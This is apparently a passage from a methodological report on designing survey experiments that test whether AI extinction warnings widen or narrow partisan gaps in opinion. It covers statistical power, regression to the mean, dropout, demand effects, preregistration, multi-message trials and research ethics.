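Asking people the same question before and after a treatment may shrink the estimated effect. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments in each of three samples, with 13,163 people in total. They randomly assigned people to answer a question either only after the treatment or both before and after it. The estimated effect was smaller among people asked twice in 16 of the 18 comparisons,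 perhaps because they wanted to be consistent. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, since the gain in precision usually outweighs the reduction in the estimated effect.

Their results are less encouraging for gap effects. One of the six experiments told people that Democrats favour importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans oppose it. This widened the party gap by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1 when people answered once, and by 0.068 when they answered twice. An effect that shrinks by 38% takes 2.6 times as many people to detect, so asking twice would help only if r were above about 0.79. The 38% is a rough estimate, and the shrinkage was statistically significant in only one of the three samples. The invented study asks the first question two weeks early, so people are less likely to remember their answer. That might reduce the shrinkage,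 but Jordan and colleagues varied the distance between the two questions only within a single survey.

The follow-up a month later has much less power. If 82% of participants return, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the comparison between the extinction warning and the placebo will involve 2,624 people and can detect a gap effect of 0.22σ. But in the trial by Voelkel and colleagues, effects on hostility had faded to about 32% of their original size after two weeks. If a gap effect of 0.2σ faded as much, it would shrink to 0.064σ, and detecting it would take more than 30,000 people. The team can therefore use the follow-up to rule out a large lasting effect, but a non-significant result wouldn't show that the effect had vanished.

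### False signs of convergence

Several things can make worried people and sceptics seem to move closer together when no one has changed their mind.

People who give an unusually low or high answer tend to give a more typical one next time. This is called regression to the mean, and it could also have affected the AI Impacts polls. If the spread of answers stays the same, the gap between groups defined by their first answers shrinks to about r times its original size, where r is the correlation between first and second answers. With a correlation of 0.64, a gap of 3.0 points on a worry scale would shrink to 1.9 without any message. The gap also shrinks this way among people who read the placebo, so comparing the message with the placebo removes the problem.

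Ceiling effects are harder to deal with, because a control group doesn't remove them. If most worried people already give mandatory tests the highest rating, any persuasive message will appear to close the gap. The team should run a small pilot to see how many people choose the highest answer. If many do, it can ask a more demanding question, such as whether people would support tests that delayed new AI products by a year. It should also repeat the analysis of extinction estimates in log odds.

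Dropout can make opinions appear to converge if the message drives away the people who disagree with it most. Suppose half of the sceptics rate their worry at 2 and half at 4, for an average of 3.0. The extinction warning annoys those at 2, and 40% of them close the survey. The remaining sceptics average 3.25, so they seem to have become more worried although nobody's opinion has changed. Comparison with the placebo group can't correct this, because a text about road repairs won't annoy the same people.

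Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between conditions, or between people of different parties, races, sexes or levels of education. The team should also check each combination of group and text, since overall dropout rates could be equal even if sceptics dropped out after one text and worried people after another. Because the earlier survey recorded the original views of everyone who leaves, the team can calculate how the result would change if those people had kept their opinions, or had moved in the opposite direction from everyone else. Battiston and colleagues re-interviewed only 26% of their participants, so the same calculation for their study would rule out almost no conclusions.

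Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling some of 2,252 online participants what the researchers expected. In one experiment, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected generosity, 57% believed this was the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those told nothing. The first group gave away 35 cents on average and the second gave 32, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, which tried to change attitudes to a group, revealing the hypothesis moved ratings by no more than about 0.3 points out of 100. An earlier study, *Demand effects in survey experiments*, replicated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and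 also found that revealing the purpose did not change the results.

Woodley and colleagues conclude that an effect above 0.2σ is unlikely to come entirely from participants' desire to please researchers, but that desire could still produce a gap effect of 0.1σ. The bias may also differ between groups. Woodley and colleagues cite a study in which keen players of violent video games understated their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to gaming. Sceptics who suspect that a survey is trying to frighten them could react the same way, making the gap look wider, while sceptics who go along with the survey out of politeness would make it look narrower.

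Kim and colleagues argue that participants in their experiment were unlikely to guess which result the researchers wanted, because everyone did the same task, a conversation with a chatbot. Everyone in the invented study also does the same task, reading a short text by a former politician. The team could test for bias directly by telling a random tenth of participants the hypothesis, but with 480 people this test would detect only a large difference in the gap effect.

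### Many comparisons and null results

With so many groups and questions, some striking results will appear by chance. The invented study has four kinds of outcome, two ways of dividing people (by party and by prior view), two warnings to compare with the placebo, and two dates, which makes 32 gap effects. If all the true effects were zero and the tests were independent, there would be an 81% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The team could require a p-value below 0.0016 from each test, but it would then need about twice as many people.

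A better plan is to name one main test in advance, here the extinction warning's effect on the party gap in support for mandatory testing, measured immediately after reading. The team then reports the other 31 tests as exploratory. Data Colada caricatures the alternative as a researcher who gets a disappointing p-value of 0.14, then divides participants by their father's age and gets 0.048.

Subgroup findings can be hard to judge when a study examines many characteristics, because some differences may appear by chance. Battiston and colleagues report that their speeches about AI and jobs increased polarisation among people over 65, people outside work and education, people with negative feelings about technology, and people whose jobs are highly exposed to AI. They also looked at other characteristics, including attitudes to risk, knowledge of AI, political ideology and country. Some of the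 four results may reflect real differences, but a new experiment would have to confirm them.

Preregistration works only if the plan is specific. The team should publish the exact wording of every question, the cut-off between worried people and sceptics, the rules for removing careless respondents, the weights and the main regression. Wang's registration publishes the outcomes, sample size and power calculation, but readers have to request access to the analysis plan. The registration was last revised on 6 September 2026, 16 days after the planned start of the experiment. A team can have good reasons to keep its plan private while people are still taking part, since they might find it online. Publishing the plan when data collection ends would let readers check whether the analysis followed it.

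The plan should also say which results would count as finding no meaningful change. With 3,200 people, the margin of error on the gap effect is about 0.14σ, so an estimate close to zero would mean the warning probably didn't widen or narrow the party gap by more than that. This would be useful to campaigners who fear that talking about extinction will divide the parties. A study of 1,000 people would have a margin of 0.25σ, which is too wide to reassure them.

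Researchers and sponsors have less incentive to publish a null result, and if they publish only the studies in which a message divided people, readers will think this happens more often than it does. Some journals agree to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. If no journal will, the team can commit in its registration to posting the data and results by a fixed date.

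### Comparing many messages at once

If a campaign group or foundation wants to compare ten messages, testing them in separate experiments is risky because each experiment may use different participants and questions. Voelkel and colleagues avoided this problem by testing all their treatments in one experiment with the same outcomes and control groups.

"Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" drew its treatments from an open call that offered authorship and cash prizes. The call attracted 252 proposals from 419 people in 17 countries, and a panel of 29 academics and practitioners helped choose the 25 to test. Eighteen of those had not appeared in earlier research. An open call on AI risk could invite proposals from people who worry about extinction and people who think the worry is overblown, which would make the organisers less likely to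 test only the arguments they already like.

A shared control group also saves money because the study needs fewer participants. The most efficient size for the control group is roughly the size of one message group multiplied by the square root of the number of messages. With 25 treatments, it should be five times as large as each treatment group. Voelkel and colleagues came close to this ratio, with 5,601 people in their main control group and about 1,000 in each treatment group. To detect a gap effect of 0.2σ for each message, an AI trial with ten messages and a shared control group would need about 13,600 people, while ten separate experiments would need 31,360.

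Even the trial by Voelkel and colleagues was too small to measure differences between groups well, as they acknowledge. With about 1,000 people per treatment, it could reliably detect a party difference in a treatment's effect on hostility only if that difference was at least around 4 points out of 100, while the average effect of the treatments was 5 points. Anyone who wants to rank messages by how they affect the gap between groups needs to plan for a large enough sample from the start. They should also expect the top-ranked message to do less well next time, because it probably came first partly through luck. Retesting the best two or three messages on new people would give a fairer estimate of their effects.

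A trial of this kind is more useful for learning what affects people's attitudes than for producing something to broadcast. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combines 77 treatments from 25 studies and finds that they reduced hostility between partisans by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, but that the effect faded within two weeks. In two further experiments, giving people several treatments at once or repeating treatments made little difference to the size or duration of the effect. Voelkel and colleagues found slightly more lasting effects, with six of ten treatments still reducing hostility significantly after two weeks, but they had followed up mostly the strongest treatments. *Why Depolarization is Hard* concludes that lasting change will probably depend on how political leaders behave and the incentives they face. For AI, that might mean testing what happens when leaders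 of both parties support the same law, though an advertisement alone could not bring about that support.

### Ethics and control of the study

Closing a partisan gap isn't politically neutral. If the Republican messenger's warning raised Republicans' support for mandatory tests to the Democrats' level, the team would call this depolarisation, but opponents of mandatory tests would have lost support. If only the sponsor knows which text worked, it gains an advantage in persuading the public.

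The team could therefore share the results with the side that loses from a message before anyone uses it in a campaign. Opponents could then point out errors, prepare a reply, or propose a rebuttal for the next experiment. This would also improve the research, since most people who hear a warning outside a survey will also hear the reply. Few campaign groups will pay for research that helps their opponents, so the team has good reason to look for funding elsewhere or have organisations on both sides share the cost. If a text increases hostility or support for violence, publishing it may be unwise because anyone who wants to divide people could use it. The team could instead describe the result publicly and give the text only to other researchers.

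The extinction warning might distress some participants, so the team should tell everyone afterwards what the study was for, what specialists disagree about, and how to withdraw their answers. Kim and colleagues presented their follow-up as an unrelated study, which makes people less likely to repeat their earlier answers just to be consistent. Researchers who use this small deception should explain it at the end.

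Deception is more serious when it reaches people outside the study. Battiston and colleagues added about 30 fake signatures to each of their petitions in each country so that real signers wouldn't worry about being identified. Three petitions in three countries would make about 270 fake signatures, while only about 3% of the 11,418 participants, or roughly 340 people, signed. The petitions were on Change.org, a public website whose visitors had not agreed to take part in an experiment and could not tell how much of the support was genuine.

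Sponsors can influence a study before it has any results by choosing the question, the wording and the comparison. A contract should let the researchers publish whatever they find, require them to release the full questionnaire, and prevent the sponsor from seeing the results early enough to stop the study at a convenient moment. Disclosing the funding isn't enough, because readers still can't tell what the sponsor asked the researchers to leave out.

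Having worried and sceptical researchers design the study together would protect against bias on both sides. This kind of adversarial collaboration is easier for a message experiment than for the question of extinction itself, because the result arrives in weeks. Each side could approve the warning, the placebo and the definition of a sceptic, then write down the effect it expects on the gap and the result that would change its mind. Recording predictions is useful because it shows how surprising the results are, as it did when Voelkel and colleagues collected predictions from specialists. A neutral statistician could run the main analysis with the texts labelled only A, B and C, and learn which was which at the end.

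Working together takes longer, and the two sides may settle on a warning so cautious that it persuades nobody. But they don't have to agree on every word. If the worried researchers want to say that AI "could kill everyone" and the sceptics will accept only "could cause a catastrophe", they can randomly assign half of the readers to each version and compare their responses.
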